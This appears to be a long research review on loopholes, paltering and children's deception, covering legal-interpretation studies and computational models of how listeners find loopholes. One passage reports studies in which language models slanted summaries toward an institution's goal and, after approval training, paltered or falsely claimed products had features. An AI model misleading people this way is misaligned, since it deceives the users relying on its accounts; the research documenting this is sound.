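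Parece and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that they decided for themselves which stories counted as moral. They suggest asking one group how immoral each situation is and another how bad the loophole is. They expect people to judge a loophole as worse the more immoral the situation is, with no sharp line between the two kinds of story.

### Why refusal still looked worse side by side

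In a second experiment, 150 adults saw the loophole and the refusal together and chose which would get the listener into more trouble. They picked the loophole about 15 percent of the time for the neutral stories, going by the paper's regression results, and about 32 percent of the time for the moral stories. Adults again judged loopholes more harshly in the moral stories, but they still usually chose refusal as the worse behaviour.

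This result can be consistent with the first experiment, in which moral loopholes and refusals got roughly equal ratings. That experiment found no clear difference, but it didn't rule one out. The estimated difference was 0.25 points in favor of loopholes, and the data fit anything from about 0.6 points in their favor to loopholes being rated slightly worse than refusals. If the true difference is small and favors loopholes, we should expect both results.

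Forcing people to choose can also turn a tiny difference into a large majority. Suppose 100 people all think keeping the package would get Finn into slightly more trouble than swapping it. On a scale of whole numbers, most of them might give both an 8. If they have to pick the worse one, all 100 will pick keeping it.

The two-thirds figure is less precise than it looks. The analysis of the choices treats every answer as independent, although each person gave twelve answers and everyone in a group judged the same twelve stories. A few stories in which refusing seemed especially bad could account for much of the majority. The ratings analysis allowed for differences between people and between stories, which is partly why its result was more cautious.

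The experiments suggest that loopholes lose most of their advantage over open refusal in moral situations, but adults didn't generally judge them to be worse than refusal, even though a wife who leaves Bill for Ted may seem worse than one who refuses to leave him. This surprised the researchers, who wondered whether no response can seem worse than open refusal, or whether they had tried too few situations.

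A later version of the paper adds a third experiment, in which 453 adults judged blame, permissibility and offence. Parece and colleagues found that moral context again changed how people judged loopholes relative to refusals. The earlier result is therefore less likely to have depended on asking about trouble, a judgment that partly reflects how strict the speaker seems.

### What plausible deniability leaves out

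Parece and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the explanation that only Omar has a believable excuse. Omar can say he thought only the kitchen mattered, but nobody would believe that Finn thought his friend objected to one particular package.

They doubt that the excuse is believable even in neutral cases. The teenager's mother won't accept that her daughter was confused about what headphones are for, and they say such claims would fail the "giggle test". They also think the explanation is circular. The reason Finn can't claim to have misunderstood seems to be that nobody could misunderstand a moral request, which assumes that moral requests are special without explaining why.

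The doubt about believability applies to some stories more than others. The teenager's excuse isn't believable, but Omar's housemate mentioned the kitchen, and people sometimes ban ball games in one room to protect the plates. Perhaps adults were more lenient in stories where a real misunderstanding was possible. Researchers could test this by asking people how believable each excuse is and checking whether the more believable ones get people out of more trouble.

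The circularity is also avoidable. A misunderstanding excuses Omar completely, because his only offence was ignoring his housemate. Finn ignored his friend, but he also stole a package, which would be wrong even if his friend had said nothing. Even if both men's excuses were equally believable, Finn's would cover only the smaller of his two offences.

On this account, deniability can help explain why neutral loopholes get people into little trouble, but Finn is in trouble mostly because of the theft. Parece and colleagues similarly suggest that moral loopholes may get people into more trouble because they do more harm, but they hadn't tested this.

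In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues had given deniability a larger role. They suggested that people might respond less generously to a loophole once both sides know that the listener understood the request, and that this might be one reason older children use fewer loopholes. A mother may believe that a five-year-old misunderstood "no more Xbox", but she is unlikely to believe it of a fifteen-year-old, and by that age the joke has probably stopped being funny too.

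They also predicted that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her instead might get into more trouble than one who keeps hitting. The later experiments suggest that the two would get into about the same amount of trouble, if people judge children as they judge adults.

### Breaking the law and deserving blame

A request usually comes from one person, who can explain what it was for. Laws have many authors and apply to people who never met the people who wrote them, so it is less obvious whose purpose counts. Legal philosophers who follow H. L. A. Hart think a rule's text is at least sometimes enough to decide whether it covers a case, while those who follow Lon Fuller think nobody can understand a rule without considering its purpose (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020, *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*).

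Most people seem to agree with each side, but on different questions. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022) reports a survey experiment that Hannikainen led in 15 countries. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents has police punish any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash that contains alcohol, which breaks the law as written but endangers no one. Another has taken ecstasy, which defeats the law's purpose but doesn't show up on a breathalyser.

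According to Parece and colleagues, participants tended to say that acts like using the mouthwash broke the law but deserved no moral blame, and that acts like taking the ecstasy deserved blame but didn't break the law. The pattern was a matter of degree, since both a law's text and its purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken it. But it shows how a person who uses a loophole can be right that he broke no rule and still be blamed.

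In earlier experiments, reported in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) tested whether people would punish such acts. Participants imagined being the driver in situations familiar to American drivers, then said whether they had acted legally, whether they had violated the law's intention, and whether they should get a ticket. The table gives results from three experiments, with 81, 61 and 60 adults.

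| What the driver did | Text | Purpose | "Illegal" | "Violated the intention" | "Should get a ticket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | Broken | Kept | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Drove at 87 mph on the same road | Broken | Defeated | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parked over the line, beside a wall | Broken | Kept | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parked over the line, into the next space | Broken | Defeated | 93% | 97% | 97% |
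| Used a disabled space while disabled, but without the special plate | Broken | Kept | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Used a disabled space with the plate, but while not disabled | Kept | Defeated | 23% | 80% | 33% |

The speeding results could just mean that people forgive small offences, because 87 mph is a much bigger breach than 57. Garcia and colleagues used the parking photographs to address this possibility. In both photographs the car is over the line, but in one it blocks a space and in the other it is only close to a wall. Nearly everyone would ticket the driver who blocked a space, and about half would ticket the one near the wall.

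Only the last driver in the table did anything like using a loophole. Garcia and colleagues emphasise that a third of participants would ticket this driver, although the law as written allowed the parking. They conclude that people can be blamed without breaking the letter of a law.

The numbers are too small to support that firmly. Ten people in this group wanted a ticket, and seven in the group thought the parking was illegal. If all seven were among the ten, only three people wanted a ticket for something they considered legal. More people, 57 percent, would ticket the disabled driver without a plate, though a difference of that size could be chance. The text of the rule therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its purpose when people decided about tickets.

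This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey in 15 countries. A parking ticket is a penalty for breaking a parking rule, and someone might think the driver with the borrowed privilege behaved disgracefully but still see no grounds for a ticket. Garcia and colleagues used tickets as a stand-in for blame, which works well for speeding but badly for loopholes.

People might also have judged the driver leniently because they imagined themselves in the driver's place. Another experiment partly addresses this concern. In it, 122 adults judged speeding, failing to declare a $500 fee, and exceeding the daily fishing limit by two fish, with either themselves or somebody else as the offender. Whether the offender was themselves or somebody else, people who thought the act violated the law's intention were more likely to favour punishment.

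### Why strangers and lawyers favour the text

Hannikainen and colleagues also tested why people rely on a rule's wording when deciding whether someone broke it. In one experiment, pairs of participants had an incentive to give the same answer without communicating. This incentive made them follow the rule's literal meaning more closely.

Suppose 70 percent of people think that an act defeats a law's purpose and 30 percent disagree. If two strangers each give their own view, they will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If both follow a clearly worded text, they will agree every time. Even someone who cares about the purpose will do better by following the text, as long as he expects his partner to do the same.

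Kevin Tobia, a law professor who worked on the research, told Georgetown Law that relying on a rule's text can make it easier to reach a conclusion when people have different views, and that coordination is valuable in itself. For example, people who disagree about the purpose of a drink-driving law can still agree on a breathalyser reading.

Wording a rule so that it is easy to check can create loopholes. Garcia and colleagues point out that an officer can look for a disabled plate much more easily than examine each driver's health, so lawmakers write the rule about plates. This leaves a loophole for someone who has a plate but no disability. Similarly, the boat-race agent had a loophole because its designers used a score that was easy to measure.

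Legal experts relied on the text even more than other people did. Hannikainen found that they were more inclined to set aside their moral view of an act altogether when deciding whether it broke a rule. Legal training may teach people to separate the two judgments, or people who already do so may be more likely to become lawyers. Reliance on the text also differed between countries, because moral views affected judgments of rule-breaking more in some than in others.

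Following the text of a law isn't always fairer in practice. Garcia and colleagues warn that officers could hold people they think look foreign to the letter of the law and judge everyone else by its spirit. Such an officer could defend every ticket by citing the law's wording.

This gives little help to a child at home. Strangers need a law's text because they can't ask its makers what they wanted, but a father who said "no more M&M's" can explain that he meant sweets in general. A child with two parents is in a slightly better position, because the parents may disagree about whether the rule was meant to protect the child's teeth or appetite for dinner, and agree only on its wording.

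### Harm, bad faith and insult

Finn's friend might be angry because a neighbour lost a package, because Finn pretended not to understand, or because Finn treated the friend as a fool by pretending. None of the studies fully separates these reasons.

There is good evidence that people care about harm. Adults judged the child who went out with the dog more harshly than the one who ate all the popcorn. Wording can't explain the difference, because the popcorn child didn't have a loophole. But harm alone wouldn't explain why people distinguish the mouthwash from the ecstasy in only some of their judgments, and it wouldn't settle whether Finn's trick makes his theft worse.

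In their last experiment, Garcia and colleagues tried to compare harm with a law's purpose. Forty adults watched a news report about Ronald Westbrook, a 72-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had wandered from home and knocked on a homeowner's door in Georgia. The homeowner went outside and shot him dead. The sheriff said the case might fall under the state's "stand-your-ground" law on self-defence.

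People who thought the homeowner had violated that law's intention also tended to find him culpable, with a correlation of 0.60. Their ratings of harm to others were almost uncorrelated with culpability (0.02). But everyone had watched the same killing, so the experiment couldn't show how people would respond to more or less harm. People who already considered the homeowner guilty might also have concluded, for that reason, that the law couldn't have been meant to cover him.

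Bad faith is harder to assess because the stories, including Finn's, usually leave out what the person was thinking. Garcia and colleagues studied the intention behind the law and left the driver's intention for future research. To find out how much bad faith matters, researchers would have to compare Finn with a man who takes the second package because he honestly thinks it is his.

Adults predicted that a loophole would upset people less than a refusal in neutral stories and about equally in moral stories. If people mainly resented being treated as fools, a loophole should upset them more, since a refusal is at least honest. Any insult from being treated as a fool must therefore be smaller than whatever makes loopholes easier to forgive, or else cancel it out only when the act is immoral.

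The experiment that Parece and colleagues added later comes closest to measuring the insult, because it has separate questions about offence, blame and permissibility. But the answers are all reactions to the same act, and the friend could be offended by the theft as easily as by the trick. Returning the second package would put things right if the friend cares only about the neighbour's loss, but Finn would still owe an apology if the friend minds being taken for a fool.

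## Deceiving with true statements

A boy has written his English essay but hasn't started his maths. When his mother asks whether he has finished his homework, he says, "I wrote an essay." This is true, but she will probably conclude that he has finished. In *The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive*, Prodan and Visu-Petra (2022) use much the same example to illustrate paltering, which means misleading someone using only literally true statements.

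People presumably have a rule against lying because they don't want others to mislead them. The boy obeys the wording of this rule by saying nothing false, but he defeats its purpose. Paltering is therefore a speaker's version of a loophole. The girl with the tablet acts on a meaning that her father didn't intend, while the boy chooses true words that imply something false. The word "some" is useful for both. For example, the boy who finished the packet of biscuits can truthfully tell his mother that he ate some.

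The girl's loophole may work even if her father recognises it, because he might laugh or decide that it isn't worth an argument, but the boy's answer works only if his mother believes what he implied. If she asks about the maths, all he gains is being able to say that he didn't lie.

### Lying, paltering, withholding and double bluffs

| What the child does | Example | Is it true? | What he expects the listener to do |
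|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | "Yes, I finished." | No | Believe him |
| Palters | "I wrote an essay." | Yes | Believe him, and assume the rest is done |
| Withholds | He talks about football and never mentions the maths | He makes no claim about homework | Go on assuming that he has finished |
| Tells the truth to be disbelieved | His sister is guessing which hand holds a coin. He says "left", and it is in his left hand | Yes | Think he is lying, and pick the right hand |

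Psychologists often call the trick with the coin second-order lying. Prodan and Visu-Petra distinguish it from paltering by what the speaker expects. A child who palters wants the listener to trust him, while the child with the coin is counting on his sister to distrust him.

They also point out that it can be unclear whether someone who palters means to deceive. In one example, a friend admires the workmanship of a desk in a furniture maker's office, and the furniture maker replies "Thank you", although he bought the desk in a shop. He may want the credit, or he may just be polite. The boy with the essay might also have just mentioned the first piece of homework that came to mind. As with a loophole, anyone can check the words, but his mother has to infer what he meant her to believe.

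### First lies, and keeping them consistent

*The early deception survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews, 2026) estimates from parents' reports that a quarter of children have deceived someone in at least one way by 10 months, half by 16 months and nearly all by 38 months. Much of this deception involves little or no speech. The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* describes two-year-olds who pretend not to hear that it's time to tidy up, or shake their heads when a parent asks if they ate the chocolate. By three, children may claim to have eaten all their peas after eating a quarter of them. They may also truthfully complain that a sibling hit them, but leave out that they hit the sibling first.

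The complaint about the sibling is true but misleading, so by parents' accounts some children deceive this way at three. But a three-year-old might leave out her own blow simply because her sibling's blow hurt. Among 85 children, parents' survey answers were also unrelated to how the children behaved in laboratory deception tasks, and in a very small comparison, parents and early-years educators agreed poorly about the same children.

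Experiments suggest that children start lying at about three. In a University of Hamburg dissertation, Klafka found that three-year-olds lied selectively, two-year-olds did not, and four-year-olds adapted their lies to what the listener knew. Other researchers tell a child not to peek at a toy, leave the room, and then ask whether the child peeked. *Truthful but Misleading* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites one such experiment, in which 38 percent of the three-year-olds who peeked denied it, 38 percent confessed, and the rest said nothing. In a different experiment, most seven-year-olds lied.

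Children also lie more readily to get something they want. *Individual and Contextual Factors Involved in School-Age Children's Self-Serving Dishonest Behavior* (Prodan, 2023) describes an experiment by Peskin in which 29 percent of three-year-olds and 87 percent of five-year-olds lied about where a prize was so they could keep it.

Learning about other people's minds seems to be one cause of this change. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* reports an experiment with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. Those trained on what people think and know began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Those trained on physical objects instead were much less inclined to lie. The evidence linking theory of mind to loopholes is weaker, and still rests mainly on the two appearing at similar ages.

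But a child who can lie may choose not to. *The Permission Paradox* (2026) reports three studies with 279 Singaporean children aged three to six, in which researchers told some of the children they were allowed to deceive in a game. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* that this made deception less common, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps mentioning deception reminded the children that it is usually wrong. Whatever the reason, the result means that games like this measure willingness to deceive as well as ability.

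Willingness to deceive may also differ between communities. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* describes children from a community that until recently lived by hunting and gathering. They distrusted their competitors' hints about as often as urban Western preschoolers do, but they rarely deceived anyone. So the ages above may not apply everywhere.

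Children find it harder to keep up a lie than to tell one. Hu and colleagues cite research in which children between 6 and 11 weren't good at making later statements fit their first lie. Prodan tested 196 Romanian children aged 9 to 11 with a trivia game that included questions nobody could answer, such as who discovered Tunisia. When the experimenter left the room, 80 children peeked at the answers at least once, and 68 of them denied it. The children then had to explain their answers, and 58 percent of those who had lied gave at least one explanation that didn't reveal what they had seen.

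A child who palters has less to keep consistent than one who lies, because everything he said really happened. The boy with the essay can describe it in as much detail as his mother wants.

### Telling the truth to someone who expects a lie

*Children's second-order lying* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2018) tested whether children can deceive an opponent who distrusts them. A child aged four to six hid a coin in one hand, told the opponent, truthfully or not, which hand it was in, and won if the opponent guessed wrong. The opponent didn't always look in the hand the child named, so a child who lied every time would often lose. To win, children had to switch between lying and telling the truth.

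Children could do this by the age of four. Those who did it better also scored higher on understanding second-order ignorance, where one person doesn't know what another knows or is thinking. Here, the child might realise that the opponent can't tell whether the child is lying. Success was not related to understanding second-order false beliefs, where one person is wrong about what another believes.

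The four-year-olds could have succeeded without thinking about what their opponent believed. Suppose the opponent always picks the hand that the child doesn't name. A girl lies and loses, then tells the truth and wins, so she keeps telling the truth. Prodan calls this kind of second-order deception "elementary" because a player can succeed by adjusting to the opponent's actions, which takes less understanding of the opponent's mind.

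In *Truthful yet misleading* (2024), Prodan, Ding and Visu-Petra used a longer version of the game with children aged 8 to 10. According to Prodan's thesis, 72 of the 101 children reached the researchers' threshold for second-order lying. Success was again associated with understanding second-order ignorance, and also with verbal working memory. Children's accuracy averaged about 71 when they had to tell the truth to win, but 52 when they had to lie. Truth-telling had probably become a habit, because they started with a round that rewarded it and played more rounds of that kind.

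Older children were less likely to tell second-order lies, which is odd if the game measures an ability that grows with age. They may have found the game less interesting or been less willing to deceive. Parents say that children also use fewer loopholes from about age nine, and this too may be a matter of willingness.

Prodan also describes a game for 75 children aged six to eight that was harder to win by repeating whatever had worked last time. Each child hid cards with pictures of cartoon characters and told two opponents where the cards were. One opponent always looked in the box the child named, and the second always looked in the other box. The child had to keep the characters she liked and get rid of those she didn't, so the right answer depended on both the card and the opponent. In this game, children who used more complicated strategies did tend to have a better understanding of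 second-order false beliefs, as well as better self-control and visual memory.

Research on adults doesn't settle how much theory of mind contributes to deceiving with true statements. Prodan and Visu-Petra review brain-imaging studies in which areas associated with thinking about other minds were more active when people meant to deceive than when they simply told the truth. Two of these areas also interacted more when people deceived with the truth than with a lie. But in an experiment by Carrion and colleagues, adults who were better at working out what others were thinking were worse at this kind of deception. One suggested explanation is that they felt more conflict about deceiving the person in front of them.

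### True answers to awkward questions

The coin game is very different from what the boy said about his homework, because a child who says "left" only has to decide whether to be truthful, while a child who palters has to find a true statement that implies something false. Hu and colleagues studied something closer to paltering by asking children to explain something they had done.

Researchers told 79 Chinese children and teenagers, aged 6 to 18, to identify animals from their sounds without looking at a video playing behind them. Some of the sounds came from a machine, not an animal, so only a child who peeked could get those answers right. The experimenter left the room, and 51 children peeked. When he returned, he asked each child whether they had looked and how they had guessed the answers for the machine sounds. Of the 51 who had peeked, 42 denied it.

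To explain their answers, 37 children claimed some knowledge or reasoning, for example that they had seen the animal on television. Thirteen said they had just guessed. Eight changed the subject with remarks like "The sound was not clear", which was true but didn't answer the question. The odds that a child would change the subject rose by about 30 percent with each year of age.

With only eight such children, the estimate is rough, and the data fit an increase of anywhere from 3 to 63 percent a year. Six of the eight had already denied peeking, so they were using a true statement to support a lie, whereas the boy with the essay used one to avoid lying. The experiment shows that some children mislead with true statements when questioned, but not at what age they start doing so to stay within the rule against lying.

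### When children call a misleading truth a lie

By the age of four, children reliably distinguish lies from truths and think better of people who tell the truth, according to *When honesty meets modesty* (Ma, 2026). A true statement that implies something false is a harder case. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who says "She is smiling at you", knowing that the woman is angry. This isn't a lie under the definition that Vendetti (2019) takes from philosophy and psychology, because a liar has to believe that her statement is false.

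Children and adults often disagree with that definition. Antomo, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *When children aren't more logical than adults*, compared five- and six-year-olds, eight- and nine-year-olds, and adults. All three groups judged false implications to be lies, although participants still distinguished them from false statements. This held whether the implication came from the usual meaning of a word, as "some" implies "not all", or from the particular conversation.

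This is surprising because five- and six-year-olds often insist on literal meanings, and "She is smiling at you" is literally true. Antomo and colleagues suggest that children in earlier experiments understood what a speaker implied but tolerated weak or misleading wording. The stories Antomo and colleagues used suited children better and made the implication matter. A five-year-old may let it pass when someone says that Kermit ate "some" of the cakes, but object when someone uses the same word to cheat another person out of a cake.

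The children may also have been using "lie" to mean something bad that a person says. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* provides some evidence for this. It tested Chinese four- and five-year-olds, who were more likely to treat an untrue statement as the truth if its purpose was to benefit everyone involved. A bad purpose could presumably have the opposite effect and make a true statement seem like a lie. Five-year-olds were better than four-year-olds at identifying false statements, so this confusion may already be fading by the age of the youngest children Antomo and colleagues tested.

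Calling a statement a lie is also different from thinking it morally wrong. Vendetti found that preschoolers' ability to identify lies and truths was related to their understanding of simple false beliefs, while their moral judgments of lies were related to their understanding of second-order false beliefs. In research led by Victoria Talwar, older children based their moral judgments of lies and truths more on whether they would hurt anyone (McGill University, *The truth about lying*, 2016). An older child might therefore condemn a harmful truth more than a harmless lie. But there is little direct evidence of how wrong children think paltering is. In 2022, Prodan and Visu-Petra listed children's moral judgments of truthful deception as a subject for future research.

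Withholding information has had more attention. Stanford University's *Stanford scholars analyze children's ability to detect 'sins of omission'* (2017) describes experiments by Hyowon Gweon and Mika Asaba in which puppets taught the Sesame Street character Elmo how toys worked. One puppet showed him a toy's only function. Another showed him just one of a toy's four functions, which could lead him to think it had no others. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the second puppet lower ratings for teaching and helpfulness. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the better teacher first. When four-year-olds watched both before rating either, 72 percent preferred the teacher who had left nothing out.

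These children recognised that a true demonstration could be inadequate, but they may not have thought the puppet was dishonest. They rated how well it taught, and a teacher who has forgotten three of a toy's functions is as unhelpful as one who is hiding them.

Adults also adjust to speakers who rely on what they leave unsaid. Gotzner and Scontras (2026), in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, asked American adults what a speaker meant by remarks such as "The CV is not good". Some speakers habitually denied what they had implied, while others stood by it. Participants were less inclined to conclude that the CV was bad when the speaker was one who denied such implications. These speakers weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but the result suggests a drawback of paltering. Once a mother knows that her son answers this way, she may stop assuming that "I wrote an essay"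 means he has finished.

### Whether it develops before loopholes

Parents report that children start leaving out their own part in a fight at about three and using loopholes at five or six. In experiments, children win the coin game with true statements at four, but they can't reliably invent loopholes until about eight. Taken at face value, both comparisons suggest that truthful deception comes first.

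But some of these tasks are harder than others. A three-year-old can leave something out without considering how her words will sound, and a four-year-old can win the coin game by naming a hand. Neither child has to distinguish what a sentence literally means from what a listener will take it to mean. Paltering and using a loophole both require this, so they may well develop at about the same age. Children in Antomo and colleagues' study could recognise a misleading truth at five or six, but making one up is probably harder, just as children can recognise a loophole before they can reliably invent one.

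No study seems to have tested whether the same children can both find loopholes and mislead with true statements. Researchers could adapt the task in which children help a story character be sneaky. Each child would help one character get out of a bath without refusing, and help another, who has eaten all the biscuits, mislead his mother without saying anything false. If children of the same age who did well at one task also did well at the other, after accounting for vocabulary and memory, the two abilities would probably depend on a shared skill. A child who could find a loophole but not a misleading truth might understand how to exploit what someone else says before learning how to word a misleading statement.

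### Language models that mislead with true statements

Language models can also give a slanted account without stating anything false. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, for example about a financial product. Each model wrote a neutral summary, then another after reading that an institution wanted to encourage people to take part. The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier, and every model described the facts in more favourable terms, such as calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". These measures cover only the content, order and wording of the summaries, so they don't show how many readers would have formed a false belief. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found that training two older Llama models on human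 approval made paltering more frequent and more harmful. An AI judge identified the paltering. It usually agreed with the majority of human raters, but the raters often disagreed with one another about such labels. The paper's clearest figures are for outright falsehoods. When one of the models had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 12 percent of the time before this training and 68 percent afterwards.

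## Computational models of finding and judging loopholes

Suppose a father tells his daughter to put her tablet down, and she lays it on the table and keeps watching. She has worked out what he wants, found another meaning in his words, and guessed how much trouble she will be in. Psychologists have tried to describe these steps in equations that predict when people will comply, refuse or use a loophole. They started with a model of how people understand each other when they cooperate, but had to extend it because a fully cooperative listener never uses a loophole.

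### From words to meanings

The model, called Rational Speech Acts (RSA), describes how a listener works out what a helpful speaker must have meant from the words she chose (Goodman and Frank, 2016, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*). The equations below follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), but the biscuits and the numbers are invented.

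Suppose a boy thinks his mother is equally likely to want him to leave some biscuits or to let him finish the packet. She can say "You can have some" or "You can have all of them". The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out meanings that the words contradict:

*L₀(m | u) ∝ T(u, m) × P(m)*

Here *u* is what the mother says and *m* is a meaning she might intend. *T* is 1 if the words literally fit that meaning and 0 otherwise, and *P(m)* is how likely the meaning seemed before she spoke. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. "All" fits only the whole packet. "Some" literally fits both meanings, so the literal listener still gives each a 50 percent probability.

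The speaker chooses her words by imagining their effect on this literal listener:

*S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(m | u) − C(u)))*

*C(u)* is the effort of saying the words, and *α* is how reliably she picks the best words. When *α* is 1 and both sentences take the same effort, she chooses each in proportion to its chance of getting her meaning across. If she is happy for her son to finish the packet, "all" is certain to work and "some" has a 50 percent chance, so she says "all" two-thirds of the time. If she wants him to leave some, "all" cannot work, so she always says "some".

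The boy is the pragmatic listener, who reasons backwards from what she said to what she meant:

*L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)*

His mother would always say "some" if she wanted biscuits left over, but only a third of the time if she didn't. When he hears "some", he is therefore 75 percent sure that she wants him to leave some. If he thinks she chooses her words more carefully, with *α* at 4, he is 94 percent sure. This inference from "some" to "not all" is a scalar implicature, and it follows from his assumption that she is trying to help him understand.

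Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which people saw geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets between the possible answers. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and others on which shape a speaker meant. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Scontras and colleagues give an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a 60 percent chance, because someone who meant the circle could have said "circle".

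The effort term also helps explain why parents leave so much unsaid. Suppose "put the tablet down" would give a literal listener a 50 percent chance of understanding the request, while a longer sentence about the off switch would make understanding certain but take one unit of effort. The short request scores ln 0.5, or about −0.7, and the long one scores −1. The short request is therefore the better choice for the father, and its score is higher still if he can rely on his daughter to infer what he means.

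RSA can also produce honest mistakes. If it doesn't occur to the boy that his mother could have said "all", he will think she would say "some" whatever she wanted, so his estimate returns to 50 percent. This may be why young children have trouble with "some". As Goodman and Frank point out, three-year-olds seem to make similar inferences in games where the alternatives are objects they can see.

A boy who knows the alternatives can still misunderstand his mother if he expects her to be generous. If he was 90 percent sure beforehand that she would let him finish the packet, he will still be 75 percent sure after hearing "some", and he will empty the packet in good faith.

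### Why cooperation can't produce a loophole

RSA models only the boy's belief about what his mother meant. To predict what he does, we also need a rule for choosing an action. The natural rule for a cooperative listener is to do whatever the speaker would probably like best. A boy who follows this rule and is 94 percent sure that his mother wants some biscuits left will leave some, and the better he understands her, the more reliably he will obey. He finishes the packet only if he thinks she wouldn't mind, and then he isn't using a loophole.

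Adding more layers of reasoning about each other wouldn't help, because he would still do whatever he thought she wanted, even if the extra layers might change his guess about what she meant. Random slips wouldn't help either. They might occasionally lead him to finish the packet, but he would slip as often when he was full as when he was hungry. Children expect loopholes mainly from characters who don't want to do as they are told.

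*The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* argues that theories of conversation in general, including Grice's, leave out conflicts of interest because they assume people always cooperate. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, consider a driver who hints at a bribe because he can't tell whether the police officer is corrupt. A corrupt officer can take the hint, and an honest one can ignore it.

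The driver speaks vaguely because he is unsure about the officer. The girl with the tablet has no such doubt about her father, but she benefits because he can't be certain that she understood him.

### Searching for a more useful meaning

In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues sketched a way to add the listener's own goals to RSA by combining it with models of planning, in which people choose the actions they expect to bring the best results. In the combined model, the speaker's meaning is what the speaker wants to happen, and the listener can give that some weight in her own plans.

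In their sketch, the girl begins as any listener would, by working out that her father probably wants the tablet off. She then plans ahead and sees that this would end her film. If she didn't care about the film, she would switch the tablet off. Because she does care, she begins what they call a "loophole search", in which she considers what else her father's words could mean and gives more weight to the meanings that would suit her. She picks one and plans as if he had meant it.

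Bridgers and colleagues describe the re-weighting in words. The simplest way to do it is to multiply each meaning's probability by its usefulness, as in this invented example.

| What "put the tablet down" could mean | Chance that her father means it | Usefulness to the girl | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Lay it on something | 0.09 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Insult it | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |

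Insulting the tablet would suit her best, since she wouldn't have to let go of it, but this meaning is so unlikely that it ranks a distant second. The multiplication favours meanings that are both useful and fairly believable. People seem to look for roughly this in a loophole, although children who say they are eating two cookies because they can't have one apparently don't care much about being believed.

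The girl only supposes that her father meant the table. While she searches, she still believes there is a 90 percent chance that he wants the tablet off. If the re-weighting also changed this belief, she would be deceiving herself, like a boy who seizes on the first convenient meaning and never considers another. Both children would act the same way, but only the girl could say afterwards what her father had wanted, because she kept her original belief.

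If people follow these steps in this order, they should take longer to use a loophole than to comply with the same request, because they have to reject the obvious meaning before looking for another. They should also rarely notice loopholes in requests they are happy to carry out. An experimenter could test both predictions by timing people's responses to identical instructions and varying only whether they want to comply.

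The search doesn't explain why the girl needs another meaning. She could ignore her father and keep holding the tablet, which is at least as good for watching a film. Bridgers and colleagues had argued that loopholes reduce the social penalty for not cooperating, and the model needed a way to calculate that penalty.

### Being seen to cooperate

Research on politeness had already produced equations for how people want to appear. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, a man recites a poem and asks a friend what she thought of it. If the poem was terrible, she can't be both honest and kind. The model gives her a third goal, which is to have him believe that she cares about honesty and kindness:

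*U = ω₁ × informing + ω₂ × being kind + ω₃ × appearing to value both − C*

The weights *ω* are how much each goal matters to the speaker, and *C* is again the effort of speaking. To calculate the third goal, the speaker imagines her listener inferring from the remark what kind of person would make it. The model's speaker preferred indirect remarks such as "It wasn't terrible" when she wanted to seem to be balancing honesty and kindness, but had no particular preference for them when she wanted only to seem honest or only to seem kind. Yoon and colleagues found that the model with all three goals predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer goals. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) has since fitted this model to language models' answers in a similar task.

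A loophole, like the friend's "It wasn't terrible", lets someone appear to serve a goal without fully serving it. But the friend may care about the poet's feelings, while the girl may only want to look as if she tried.

Qian, Bridgers, Taliaferro, Parece and Ullman (2024) put a concern for appearances into a model of loopholes in *Ambivalence by design*. Their listener weighs her own interests against the speaker's, and takes away the penalty that she expects for seeming uncooperative. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is:

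*V(a) = w × own(a) + (1 − w) × speaker(a) − k × P(uncooperative | a)*

Here *own(a)* and *speaker(a)* are how good the result of action *a* is for the listener and the speaker, and *w* is the weight the listener gives her own interests. The penalty is *k*, and *P(uncooperative | a)* is the chance that someone who saw the action would conclude that she wasn't trying to cooperate.

To find this chance, the listener imagines a naive observer who is judging a naive listener. The observer considers whether the girl wants to cooperate, but not that she might have chosen her action because it looks innocent. The loophole has value for her because he overlooks this possibility.

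Suppose the observer thinks cooperative and uncooperative children are equally common. He imagines 1,000 of each hearing "put the tablet down". He expects 300 of the cooperative children to misunderstand, lay the tablet on the table and keep watching. He expects 200 of the uncooperative children to do the same because it is comfortable. Of the 500 children who do this, 200 are uncooperative, so a child who does it has a 40 percent chance of being uncooperative.

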